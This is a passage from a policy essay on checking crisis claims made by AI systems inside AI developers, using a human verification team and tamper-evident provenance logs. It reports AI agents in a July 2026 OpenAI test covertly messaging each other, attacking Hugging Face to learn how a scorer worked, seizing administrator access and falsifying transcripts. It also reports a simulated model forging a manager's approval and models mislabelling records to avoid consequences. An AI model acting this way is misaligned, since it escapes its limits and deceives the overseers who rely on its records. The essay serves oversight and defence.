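Hospitals call this arrangement "break-glass" access, after the glass over a fire alarm. A doctor opens a record that the normal rules would block, usually after giving a reason, and the system logs the access for later review. Røstad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), explains that care is too unpredictable for strict rules and that in a crisis the availability of information matters more than privacy. HL7's *Electronic Health Record System Functional Model, Release 2.1.1*, a health-data standard, gives examples of emergency access ranging from a single laboratory result to a "site mode" that grants it to all users at once.

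In practice the exception can become routine. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a hospital that relied heavily on such mechanisms. It found that staff used them too often and too widely for the uses to count as exceptions, and that the log was too large to audit for misuse. A later review, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, cites a Norwegian study in which 12,298 staff, about 45% of users, had opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorizing themselves.

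Most of the staff in these figures may have been treating patients whose care did not fit the access rules, so the figures don't show that they were snooping. But a dishonest user is hard to find among thousands of honest ones. *A Criticism of the Current Security, Privacy and Accountability Issues* (2015) cites earlier work that found emergency access to be one of the easiest routes to unauthorized data, because a plausible reason is enough. The Norwegian Directorate of eHealth's *Fact sheet 14 Access control* says each use should be followed up as a deviation from normal procedure, which few hospitals could do for tens of thousands of records.

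Narrower access and faster review would help. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) proposes releasing only the smallest set of records relevant to the emergency. Software can also pick out suspicious cases. In a trial described in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, a medical centre's monitoring system flagged 444 employees for unauthorized access over seven months, and about half of them received a warning the same night. An AI developer should have far fewer real emergencies than a hospital, so people could review every use of emergency power, as long as staff did not start using it for ordinary work.

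The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the US law on spying on foreign powers and their agents inside the country, adds an outside reviewer and a deadline. Normally the government needs an order from a special court before electronic surveillance. In an emergency, the Attorney General can authorize surveillance first, after reasonably determining that there is no time to get an order and that the facts would support one. The government must tell a judge of the court when he or she does so, and apply for an order as soon as practicable and within seven days.

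Without a court order, the surveillance must end when the government has the information it sought, when the court refuses, or after seven days, whichever comes first. If the court refuses, the government generally cannot use the results as evidence. It also cannot use or disclose information about Americans without their consent, unless the information points to a threat of death or serious injury. These rules reduce the reward for claiming a weak or invented emergency, but officials still know what they heard. Congress set the time limit at 24 hours in 1978, then extended it to 72 hours in 2001 and seven days in 2008.

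An emergency power can be used before it is reviewed if misuse would do limited harm, the person using it cannot alter the record of its use, and the reviewer will still be able to revoke it and punish abuse. An investigator's logged access to one engineer's messages could meet these conditions. It would invade the engineer's privacy if the suspicion was wrong, but it would not give the investigator control of the company.

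Unlogged access to model weights fails them all. Within a day, an executive could copy the weights, delete the evidence or start training a model with a secret loyalty, and a reviewer arriving on the seventh day might find nothing wrong. In the OpenBrain story, the government's oversight committee also arrived too late. A power that can do damage before it is reviewed needs prior approval, preferably from someone outside the company.

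## A human-run team that tests the claim

While the decision to grant an emergency power is pending, the verification team tests the claim behind it. The company appoints the members before any alarm, and they tell the decision-makers how likely the claim is to be true. They do not decide whether to grant the power, and they leave containment to the security staff.

No developer is publicly known to have such a team. The closest test of the idea came after an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. Three outsiders spent six days inside the company working out what its AI agents had done.

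### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release could hack. It meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had already worked out how to generate the answers to their test, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their records and fail them for cheating. Most joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked.

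OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs. OpenAI reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that responders traced it to a hacking test whose agents were using a shared software store as a message board. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. About a week later, the store crashed under the agents' activity, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they knew of. Testing resumed on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for incident response understood what the message board meant. Agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not connect the break-in to its agents until 20 July.

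This was a missed alarm. The warning was true and people investigated it within the day, but they did not ask whether the agents were still under control.

### The team's work, step by step

Take the earlier example, in which a monitoring agent reports that an engineer is copying model weights out of the company.

To preserve the evidence, the team first copies the relevant logs to storage that the engineer, the monitoring agent and the executive who wants more power cannot write to. It also saves the agent's version, instructions and inputs so that someone can run it again. Delay can make it hard to establish later that the records are unaltered. OpenAI copied the agents' message board on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained administrator rights that could have let them alter it. Wijk and colleagues thought tampering unlikely but could not rule it out. Containment can also make evidence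 unavailable. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model, which had powered about 95% of the attacking agents, so the investigators could not run experiments on it.

The team then restates the claim so that evidence could disprove it. "An engineer is stealing the weights" is too vague, so the team might restate it as "Between 1 and 3 a.m. on Tuesday, this account sent at least 500 gigabytes of weight files to a computer outside the company." The restated claim must also bear on the decision. In June, OpenAI's responders correctly established that a test had caused the alert, but the decision about stopping the test depended on whether the agents were staying within its limits.

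Before collecting anything more, the team lists rival explanations and writes down what each would leave behind.

| Explanation | What the team would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Error | An approved backup or transfer at that hour, which the agent misread |
| Test artefact | A security exercise on the calendar, or an account that exists only for testing |
| Fabrication by the AI | No such entry in the log that the agent cites |
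| Planted evidence | An entry in that log, but no matching traffic in the network provider's records |
| Real theft | Matching traffic in both places, and no approval |

Writing the list early makes it harder to explain away awkward findings later. It also shows the team which record to fetch first. Here the network provider's record is the most useful, because the team can use it to tell a real transfer from an invented or forged one. It doesn't show whether a real transfer was a theft or an approved backup, so the team would still have to ask the person who approves transfers.

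The team has to get its evidence by a route that the AI making the claim does not control. If that AI supplies the log, the search tool and the summary, the team is only rereading the AI's own report. OpenAI's discovery of its own part in the attack is a good model. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the network name of an OpenAI system. Because the two companies had collected their records separately, a single faulty log or AI system could hardly have produced the match.

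Next, the team tries to reproduce the finding. A member who has not seen the agent's conclusion works from the raw records and reports what they show. The team also runs the agent again on the same inputs, though ten matching answers prove little because all ten runs may share the same error. It then alters the inputs, for example by changing the engineer's name or adding an approval to the file. If the agent still reports theft with the approval in the file, it has misread the evidence.

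Finally, the team reports a probability. Suppose one in ten alarms of this kind has been real (all figures here are invented), so the odds are 1 to 9. The company's own log shows a large transfer, which the team would expect in 90% of thefts and 5% of innocent cases. The transfer is therefore 18 times as likely if the theft is real (90 divided by 5), so the odds become 18 to 9, or 2 to 1, a probability of about 67%. A second finding of the same strength would raise the odds to 36 to 1, or about 97%, but only if it were independent of the first. If it came from the same log, and someone had forged that log, the probability should stay near 67%.

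The report should give the probability, the evidence that would change it most, and any dissent in the dissenting member's own words. The team should answer separately whether the requested power would help.

### What three outsiders could check in six days

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an independent evaluator, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, visited OpenAI three times between 29 July and 16 August. Their investigation is the best measured case of outsiders checking events inside a developer. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 in free API credits for OpenAI's models. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

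OpenAI had already admitted that the attack happened, so the investigators' task was to explain the agents' behaviour, which is much larger than testing a single claim. OpenAI's exchange with Hugging Face settled whose agents were responsible in about a day, while the explanation took four weeks from agreement to publication. A verification team under pressure should therefore choose the narrowest question whose answer would show whether the emergency power is justified.

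The investigators' most useful method for such a team was testing whether they had been given enough transcripts. After the first visit they had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They drew 100 random messages from the board and looked in the set for the agents that had written them. Of the 15 messages related to the Hugging Face attack, they could trace only three. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 messages and concluded that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied a larger set, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the board. This time the investigators traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the set. Because many transcripts had gaps, they estimated that the set covered only a little over 90% of activity on the board.

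The extra data changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts. They also discovered that a word they had taken for a phase of the agents' project was an agent's name. If they had stopped after two visits, they would have written a confident but partly mistaken account, even though all their records were genuine.

The investigators could not read millions of words in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which they call "often-unreliable". These agents produced well over a thousand pages. One overlooked a large amount of data when drawing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. For example, when an attacker used stolen credentials to submit malicious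 code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description, the analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first had been too harsh, because other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have if it had. The admission received wide attention, including in Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. This is the weakest part of the example for a verification team, because if a rogue model had been deceiving the investigators more carefully, they would have been asking its close relative to find the deception.

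### The limits OpenAI set

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, covering which models took part, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed. The agreement left out whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training, how well the safeguards had worked and how OpenAI had run its own inquiry. It also left out the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which gave them administrator control of a research cluster.

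The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report, and it limited them to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. A statement at the front of the report says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. Including such a statement is sensible because it lets readers learn whether the investigators object to cuts that readers can't see.

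In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) complained that the company had "dictated the terms of the audit" and allowed data from only one week. The official period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but virtually all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later, so his one-week figure is roughly right. Blumenthal also wrote that other researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's, and asked whether the investigators had received data about them. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, objected that the only people known to have examined the incident did so "at OpenAI’s discretion and with its consent". They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony.

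The investigators were more positive. They called the exercise an "excellent precedent", thanked OpenAI for sharing more data when they asked, and stood by their conclusions. But they also disclosed that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this worry had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. In a Substack post quoted by Platformer, Cotra nonetheless wrote that the incident itself felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

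OpenAI had no legal duty to let outside investigators in, and without their investigation the public would have had only the company's account. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that this account omitted the exact prompt given to the agents, which is one of the first things a verification team would need to rule out a test artefact. Voluntary access, however, is least reliable when the company's leaders are the people under suspicion.

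### Who sits on the team, and who can dismiss them

A workable team might have five members: a security investigator who can read network records directly, an AI researcher who did not help build the system making the claim, an engineer who knows the assets supposedly at risk, someone trained in weighing evidence (such as a forensic accountant or former intelligence analyst), and one outsider. Anyone who would gain from the requested power, or whose manager would, should not serve, so the company should name a substitute for each member in advance.

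The chief executive should not choose the team's members, because the chief executive may be the person asking for emergency power. The board's independent directors could appoint them for fixed terms. Dismissing a member during an open case should also require the consent of someone outside the company, since emergency bylaws can let officers sit as directors. OpenAI already has a Safety and Security Committee that advises its board. Blumenthal asked when the committee learned of the breaches and what part it played in overseeing the investigation. A developer should specify in writing, in advance, when such a body will be told of a breach and what part it will play in overseeing the investigation.

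The team needs standing permission to collect records without asking the people who keep them. It should define its own scope. The company's lawyers should be able to redact the team's published findings but not the version that decision-makers read.

The team will need AI tools when the evidence runs to millions of words, and can use them to search, translate, decode files and put events in order. It should not use the claimant, another copy of the same model or a model from the same family, and it should not let any AI system set the final probability. Before relying on a tool, members can hide a few known cases in the data and count how many it finds. A person should then read the original of every record the conclusion depends on. Reading them all is feasible for a narrow claim about one engineer, though it was not for the whole Hugging Face incident.

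### Why people defer to machines

A human team adds little if its members accept an AI system's claims without checking them. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite contradicting evidence, or to overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, its users followed it about 65% of the time. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), the same researchers and Rosenblatt found that two-person crews made these mistakes as often as people working alone.

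Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by a wrong AI suggestion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 breast scans, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, both inexperienced and very experienced radiologists chose the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 20% among the inexperienced and 46% among the very experienced.

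In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, a study of national security decisions, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. How difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be also mattered. A developer's staff would mostly fall in the knowledgeable group, which is mildly reassuring. Its directors might not, and a crisis claim would reach them as a hard problem analyzed by a system with an excellent reputation.

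Unlike a language model, none of these aids could argue back. Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal details about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was more persuasive than the human debaters in 64% of the cases where one side did better. Without those details, it did about as well as they did.

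Schoenegger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people who earned a bonus for persuading quiz-takers. Claude was better at steering quiz-takers to both correct and wrong answers. Hackenburg and colleagues ran a much larger set of experiments for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), testing 19 models on nearly 77,000 British adults. The models persuaded mainly by filling their messages with factual claims, and the methods that made them most persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

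These participants were members of the public discussing politics or answering quizzes, not investigators with access to logs, so the size of the effect may differ for a verification team. The models are also old, and newer ones are probably more persuasive. The finding about dense factual claims is the most worrying for a verification team, because an investigator would ordinarily take a detailed answer as a sign of good evidence.

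### Rules for contact with the claimant AI

The experiments suggest keeping the team away from the AI system's arguments until its members have formed a view of their own:

- Members see the restated claim and the raw records first. Each writes down a private estimate before reading the AI system's explanation or a colleague's estimate.
- Nobody on the team chats with the claimant. A liaison who has no vote sends it written questions and saves every answer.
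- The claimant does not learn who the members are, which leaves it less to tailor its case to.
- It also does not learn what leaders will do if the team confirms the claim. In the tests by Lynch and colleagues, Claude models often mislabelled records once they knew the consequence of an honest label.
- A factual statement in an answer counts for nothing until a member has matched it to a record from another source.
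- Members sign their estimates and explain them. Skitka and colleagues found in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) that people who expected to answer for their accuracy made fewer errors.

Security staff may still need the claimant's help to stop a theft, and they can question the claimant as much as they like. They should not share those conversations with the team until its members have written their first estimates. If the warning is true, the team will lack some useful explanation for a few hours, which matters less when containment has already begun.

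### Curveball and the limits of assigned dissent

Rules about contact will not help if the company ignores the doubts they bring out. In the years before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. German intelligence questioned him but would not give American officers direct access. The US Defense Intelligence Agency still circulated about a hundred reports based on his account, and Secretary of State Colin Powell presented it to the United Nations in February 2003. In 2011, Curveball admitted that he had made it up.

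A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb examined the failure in 2005 and found that American analysts had relied on second-hand summaries of what Curveball said. Satellite pictures showed a wall across the route his trucks supposedly used, but analysts explained this as Iraqi deception. Other sources appeared to support him, though the Defense Intelligence Agency had already labelled one of them a fabricator. A verification team that had written down in advance what it expected to find would have had to count the wall against the claim.

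Curveball already had doubters. A doctor, the only American official who had met him before the war, raised concerns about his reliability shortly before Powell's speech. A CIA officer replied that the war would happen whatever Curveball had said. An assigned critic would have received the same answer, because the people who needed the claim had already made their decision. Dissents therefore have to bypass the people who want the power and reach the person or body that can refuse it.

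After failing to foresee the Egyptian and Syrian attack of October 1973, Israeli military intelligence created a small permanent unit to argue against the prevailing assessment. Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of its research division, describes the unit in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007). Experienced officers staff the unit and examine possibilities that the rest of the service considers unlikely. Their papers go directly to the head of military intelligence and to senior decision-makers.

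The unit was still operating on 7 October 2023, when Hamas's attack surprised the same service. One case cannot show that devil's advocacy is useless, since nobody can count the errors it prevented in the previous fifty years. But readers may learn to discount objections from a unit whose job is to object to everything. Nemeth and colleagues' laboratory study, *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), also found that groups produced more original ideas when one member really disagreed than when a member had been told to disagree.

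A verification team should therefore first look for real disagreement, which the private estimates will reveal. If everyone agrees, one member can take the opposing side by finding and retrieving the record most likely to overturn the conclusion. A record is harder to dismiss than a speech. This also works when the team believes an alarm is false, in which case the critic has to look for signs that it is real. Such a critic might have helped OpenAI's responders on 27 June.

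### Claims beyond the team's expertise

The most serious objection to a human team is that it may not be able to understand what it is checking. An AI system that is better than any person at hacking or AI research could report a danger that no one on the team can evaluate. The investigators at OpenAI were specialists but still had to defer substantially to their analysis agents.

The team can often avoid the difficulty by checking a consequence of the claim. If members could not find a subtle weakness in the company's network themselves, they can ask for a harmless demonstration on an isolated copy. They can compare the total data sent with the internet provider's count without understanding how a thief hid the weights in ordinary traffic. If a rogue model is secretly using the company's computers, some machines will be busy when they are scheduled to be idle, and a technician can check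 this with a power meter. Hugging Face's staff did not have to understand OpenAI's models to confirm that the stolen credentials were theirs.

This works only when the danger has already left a trace somewhere the claimant can't reach. A rival's predicted breakthrough has left none, and a secretly disloyal model may leave none until it acts. Real physical evidence can also mislead. A meter can show that machines are running, but not whether a rogue model, an unrecorded experiment or the claimant started them.

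In such cases the team should report that it could not test the claim and keep the claim's probability close to the starting estimate. It should adjust that estimate for the AI system's confidence only as far as the system's past accuracy on similar claims justifies. The system has no track record for a kind of crisis that has never happened.

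## Provenance logs for internal reports

The verification team has to know which parts of a crisis claim came from an AI system and which came from records the system could not influence. A provenance log contains this information, so the team can find the original records without asking the AI system where they are. The team can also use the log to check whether several alarming reports have the same source.

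### What to record

For each report, the log should contain:

- the exact model version, because another version may read the same evidence differently;
- the model's instructions and who assigned the task, since a prompt that asks for threats will tend to produce them;
- the data the model read, as it stood at that moment;
- the tools it called, with the exact commands and results;
- human edits, with the editor's name and the text before and after;
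- every earlier AI summary that the report rests on.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system that also records which automated rule checked an action, whether a person approved it and which other agent delegated the work. The system leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because that reasoning may be private and the model's provider may forbid customers to log it. A developer running its own models has less excuse for leaving it out, and should keep it because the outside investigators at OpenAI learned much of what they know about the agents' motives from recorded reasoning. However, the recorded reasoning may not accurately reflect those motives.

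The same log should also record decisions by people. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) point out that organisations often leave approvals and waivers in email threads, separate from the technical records. If a manager waives a safety test because of a crisis claim, the waiver should link to that claim.

### Five reports, one observation

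PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard, supplies a vocabulary for describing provenance. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) distinguishes entities (such as a file or a report), activities (such as one run of a program) and agents (the people or software responsible). An activity uses some entities and generates others, and one entity can be derived from another.

Suppose leaders worried about stolen model weights have five documents on the table:

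| Document | Author | Derived from |
|---|---|---|
| A. Security alert | Monitoring agent | One line in a network log |
| B. Morning threat briefing | Briefing agent | A |
| C. Risk assessment of the engineer | Personnel agent | B and the engineer's calendar |
| D. Memo to the chief executive | Head of security | A and C |
| E. Second opinion | Another developer's model | B and D |

The links in all five documents, four by AI systems and one by an experienced person, lead back to the monitoring agent's reading of one line in a network log. The only other evidence is the calendar, which shows that the engineer was working late. If the agent mistook an approved backup for a theft, all five documents are wrong, so their agreement deserves little more weight than the alert alone. Software could trace these links automatically and print at the top of each briefing how many separate observations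 support it.

The links can overstate dependence. Moreau and Missier give the example of a painter who mixes a colour but never applies it to the canvas, so the painting does not derive from the paint even though the painter used it. An agent may likewise open a briefing and ignore it. The team should still assume dependence unless it has evidence against it, because wrongly assuming independence is more dangerous. The links can also miss dependence, for instance if the head of security heard about the alert in a corridor.

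Two other standards help protect the links. Software companies use in-toto to check that nobody has tampered with a program on its way to users. The project's owner specifies the steps and who may perform each one, and whoever performs a step signs a statement tying its inputs to its outputs. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes an evidence system for AI agents, objects that a fixed sequence of steps fits agents poorly because their work branches unpredictably. In-toto is better suited to the last steps, when an editor approves a finished briefing and the company delivers it, because those steps are predictable.

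C2PA's *Content Credentials*, a standard for photographs and other media, packages statements about a file's origin and edits into a signed claim. Verification software can trace the file back through its "ingredients", the earlier items that went into it. An internal report with such credentials would keep its history when someone forwarded it.

### Hashes and chains

A log of a report's history is little use if the person under suspicion can rewrite it. The basic protection is a cryptographic hash, a short code that software computes from a file. The common SHA-256 method produces a 32-byte hash for a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. It should also be practically impossible to construct another file with the same hash. A director who kept only the hash of Tuesday's briefing could therefore check on Friday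 whether a copy had been changed.

In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If an intruder changes entry 500, its new hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 501, and updating entry 501 breaks the match with entry 502. The intruder has to recompute every later entry to hide the change.

An administrator with full control of the log can do that. An edit to the newest entry can also go undetected, because no entry follows it. When Bindschaedler and colleagues edited a 10,000-entry log at ten positions, one at a time, the chain exposed every edit except the one to the final entry.

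### Merkle trees

Checking a chain means working through it entry by entry, but a Merkle tree lets someone check a single entry with very little data. For a log of eight reports, software hashes each report, joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four hashes. It repeats the pairing to get two hashes, then one, called the root. Changing any report changes the root.

To prove that report 3 is in the log, the log's keeper supplies three hashes: h4 for report 4, h12 for reports 1 and 2 combined, and h5678 for reports 5 to 8 combined. The checker hashes report 3 to get h3 and then computes, with H for the hash function and + for joining two hashes:

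- h34 = H(h3 + h4)
- h1234 = H(h12 + h34)
- root = H(h1234 + h5678)

If the result equals a root the checker already holds, the report is in the log. The checker has not seen any of the other seven reports.

Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A proof for a log of one million entries takes about 20 hashes, because doubling 1 twenty times gives 1,048,576. At 32 bytes per hash, that is 640 bytes. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design that needed only about 3 kilobytes of proof for 80 million events.

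Certificate Transparency applies this method to the certificates that browsers use to recognise genuine websites. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling note in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* that such logs could hold any kind of data. They also define a consistency proof, which shows that a log has only grown and that its older entries are intact. Someone who kept the root from when the log had four reports (h1234) needs only h5678 to confirm that the same four are in the log of eight. For a million entries, a consistency proof needs at most 21 hashes.

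### Timestamps and copies outside the company

A timestamping service receives a document's hash, adds the time and signs both with a secret key. It never sees the document itself. Anyone can check the signature, but only the service can produce it. The timestamp proves that the document existed by that time, so an executive could not write an approval on Friday and pass it off as Monday's.

Certificate Transparency logs return a signed timestamp as a receipt for each entry they accept. The holder can later demand proof that the entry is in the log, and if the log's operator cannot supply it, the operator has broken its commitment to include the entry. A verification team member with such a receipt for a written dissent could prove it if the company deleted the dissent.

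Someone with full control can still rewrite the whole log unless a copy of an earlier root is stored where that person cannot reach it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a permission system for AI agents, states that its own hash chain has this weakness. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise notes that if the operator runs the log within its own systems, everyone must still trust the operator.

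A developer should therefore send the root to outsiders, such as an auditor and the external confirmer, at short, regular intervals. Sending one root a minute comes to 46 kilobytes a day. The roots reveal nothing about the reports, so the risk of a spy reading the outside copies is no excuse to stop logging. An insider could still alter entries added since the last root was sent.

The recipients have to compare their roots with each other. Laurie and colleagues warn that a dishonest log operator can show different versions of the log to different people. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this by creating a second, internally consistent version of a log at ten points. Their checks caught all ten when they had an outside copy of the root, and none without it.

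They published their roots on a public blockchain, at an estimated cost of $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a low-cost network. A blockchain is useful when the parties to a dispute have not agreed beforehand on whom to trust. An AI developer can choose its outside recipients before any emergency, so it probably does not need a blockchain.

### A sealed record can still be false

Provenance logs can show that nobody has changed a record since an agent wrote it, but not that the record was true in the first place. If a monitoring agent falsely reports a theft at 2:14 a.m., the log will preserve the false report unchanged, with a reliable timestamp.

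Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Hearsay* that a hash chain can fail to detect records that were false when written. They tested a harness, the software that runs an AI agent, carries out its tool calls and usually writes the record of its work. They gave the harness a hash chain and made it write false records in 28 runs, leaving out the model's reply in half of them and adding a sentence the model had never produced in the other half. The chain passed its integrity check all 28 times. In all 16 agent frameworks they examined, the harness was the only writer of the record.

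Agents have already falsified records outside such experiments. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated at OpenAI were partly false, though all the falsification they saw was small-scale.

Records can also lose important facts without any deceit. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepted only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of tests, it dropped material from 19 of 28 unmodified runs for this or one other reason, and each record looked complete.

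Careful reading is a poor defence against tampering, and a verification team that studied a transcript for hours might still not notice that someone had changed it. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records and showed the originals and the altered copies separately to human readers, three per copy. By majority vote, the readers flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals. One AI model flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the originals.

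### Records made by the receiving system

The remedy is to have the system that receives an agent's request write the record. The server that runs the model can record its version and instructions. The file store can record which files it provided, and the document system can record edits under each editor's login. An agent that claims to have read a network log would then need a matching entry from the system that holds the log.

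*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives an invented example in which an agent's signed log lists three emails to outsiders and passes every integrity check, but the company's mail gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The fourth might have come from the agent or from a person using the same account. Investigators who had only the agent's log would not know about the fourth email.

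A separate authorization server should also record each approval, and the exact action it covers, before the agent acts. In the example by Zhao and colleagues, a user clicks "confirm" in the agent's chat window, and the agent records the click. That is weak evidence because the agent controls both the window and the record. With a separate server, Gemini 3.1 Pro could not have created permission by writing a manager's name on a form, as it did in the simulation by Lynch and colleagues. Even a genuine approval doesn't show that the manager understood what they were approving.

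Dai and colleagues measured how well a second record exposes alterations. They kept a log outside the harness of every message to and from the model, every program that started and every file that changed, and compared it with the harness's own record. In their cleanest test, with the rules fixed in advance, the comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of 84 unaltered records.

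In an earlier round, the comparison used only the exceptions that the researchers had named beforehand, and it flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records, mostly because of one harmless feature of how runs end. A developer would therefore have to tune the rules to its own systems before an emergency. The tasks also lasted at most seven minutes, while OpenAI's agents worked for days.

An attacking model with access to the rules tried to add one undetected falsehood to each of 50 records. It failed whenever it wrote new text, but succeeded when it copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record. A one-line change to the rules closed this gap, and all 50 attempts in the next round failed.

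A harness could also give the model false results. In 14 runs, the researchers had the harness report failed software tests to the model as passed, so the message log contained the false results too. But the operating system separately recorded whether the test program failed, which revealed the deception in all 11 runs where a test had failed. For a theft claim, the equivalent would be the network provider's record of how much data left the building.

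Most companies that use AI can also check their logs against the model provider's copy of each exchange. In this study, all 708 provider copies matched the researchers' log exactly. A frontier developer is its own provider, so it has no independent copy to check against. Someone with enough access could change both copies, which makes it more important to send roots outside the company.

### What to keep, and for how long

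If 30,000 agents, about as many as Anthropic ran in August 2026, each took one action every ten seconds, they would produce about 259 million log entries a day. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured 512 bytes per entry, mostly on simulated work. At that size, the log would grow by about 133 gigabytes a day, or 48 terabytes a year, which is small for a company that trains frontier models. Recording took about 48 microseconds per action. The prompts and files behind the entries would need much more space. In the study by Dai and colleagues, the second record took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked, although 1.08 times would have been enough.

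It is less clear whether the law requires any of this. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, but Zhao and colleagues note that the duty begins only in December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. The Act does not specify who must write the records that would settle a given dispute. An agent that writes threat briefings inside an AI developer may not count as high-risk.

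The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to keep documents about a serious incident for at least five years, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). But a crisis claim that turns out to be false may never count as a serious incident. A company could then discard the records it needs to learn how often its AI systems raise false alarms.

GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, recommends that governments specify what data frontier developers must preserve. It also recommends more reliable ways to establish which agent did what. In the United States, NIST may extend its log-management guidance to cover provenance and forensic evidence from AI systems, but MeriTalk reports that NIST has set no deadline.

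A sensible rule would be to keep the hashes permanently and the contents of routine reports for perhaps a year. When a crisis claim arrives, the company should stop scheduled deletion of everything connected to it and keep that material for at least five years, whether or not the claim was true. It should also keep a runnable copy of the model. It needs the original output too because, as ExecutiveGov notes, an AI system may respond differently to similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce.

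### Who may read the log

A complete log would be valuable to a thief because it would contain prompts, security weaknesses and private messages, including those of employees wrongly suspected. A company can store the hashes separately and encrypt the contents. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, every entry has its own key, so an investigator who needs three entries out of a thousand receives three keys and cannot work out the other keys. Each entry's tool name and time remain visible.

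The company still holds the master key, and an executive could refuse to hand anything over. The verification team should therefore be able to obtain keys without that executive's consent, perhaps from a custodian outside the company. The custodian would also need a copy of the encrypted contents, because a key is useless if someone has deleted the file.

The log should record every search, including the team's. Neither the suspect nor the AI system that made the claim should be able to read the team's searches, since the system could change its claim to fit what the team had found.

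Privacy requires some deletion. The *aiAuthZ* system erases old contents but keeps their hashes, so the log's hash chain still passes its checks. It also records each erasure as an entry. An executive could use privacy as a pretext to erase evidence, so erasing material under a deletion freeze should require the consent of someone outside the company.

### When an executive switches logging off

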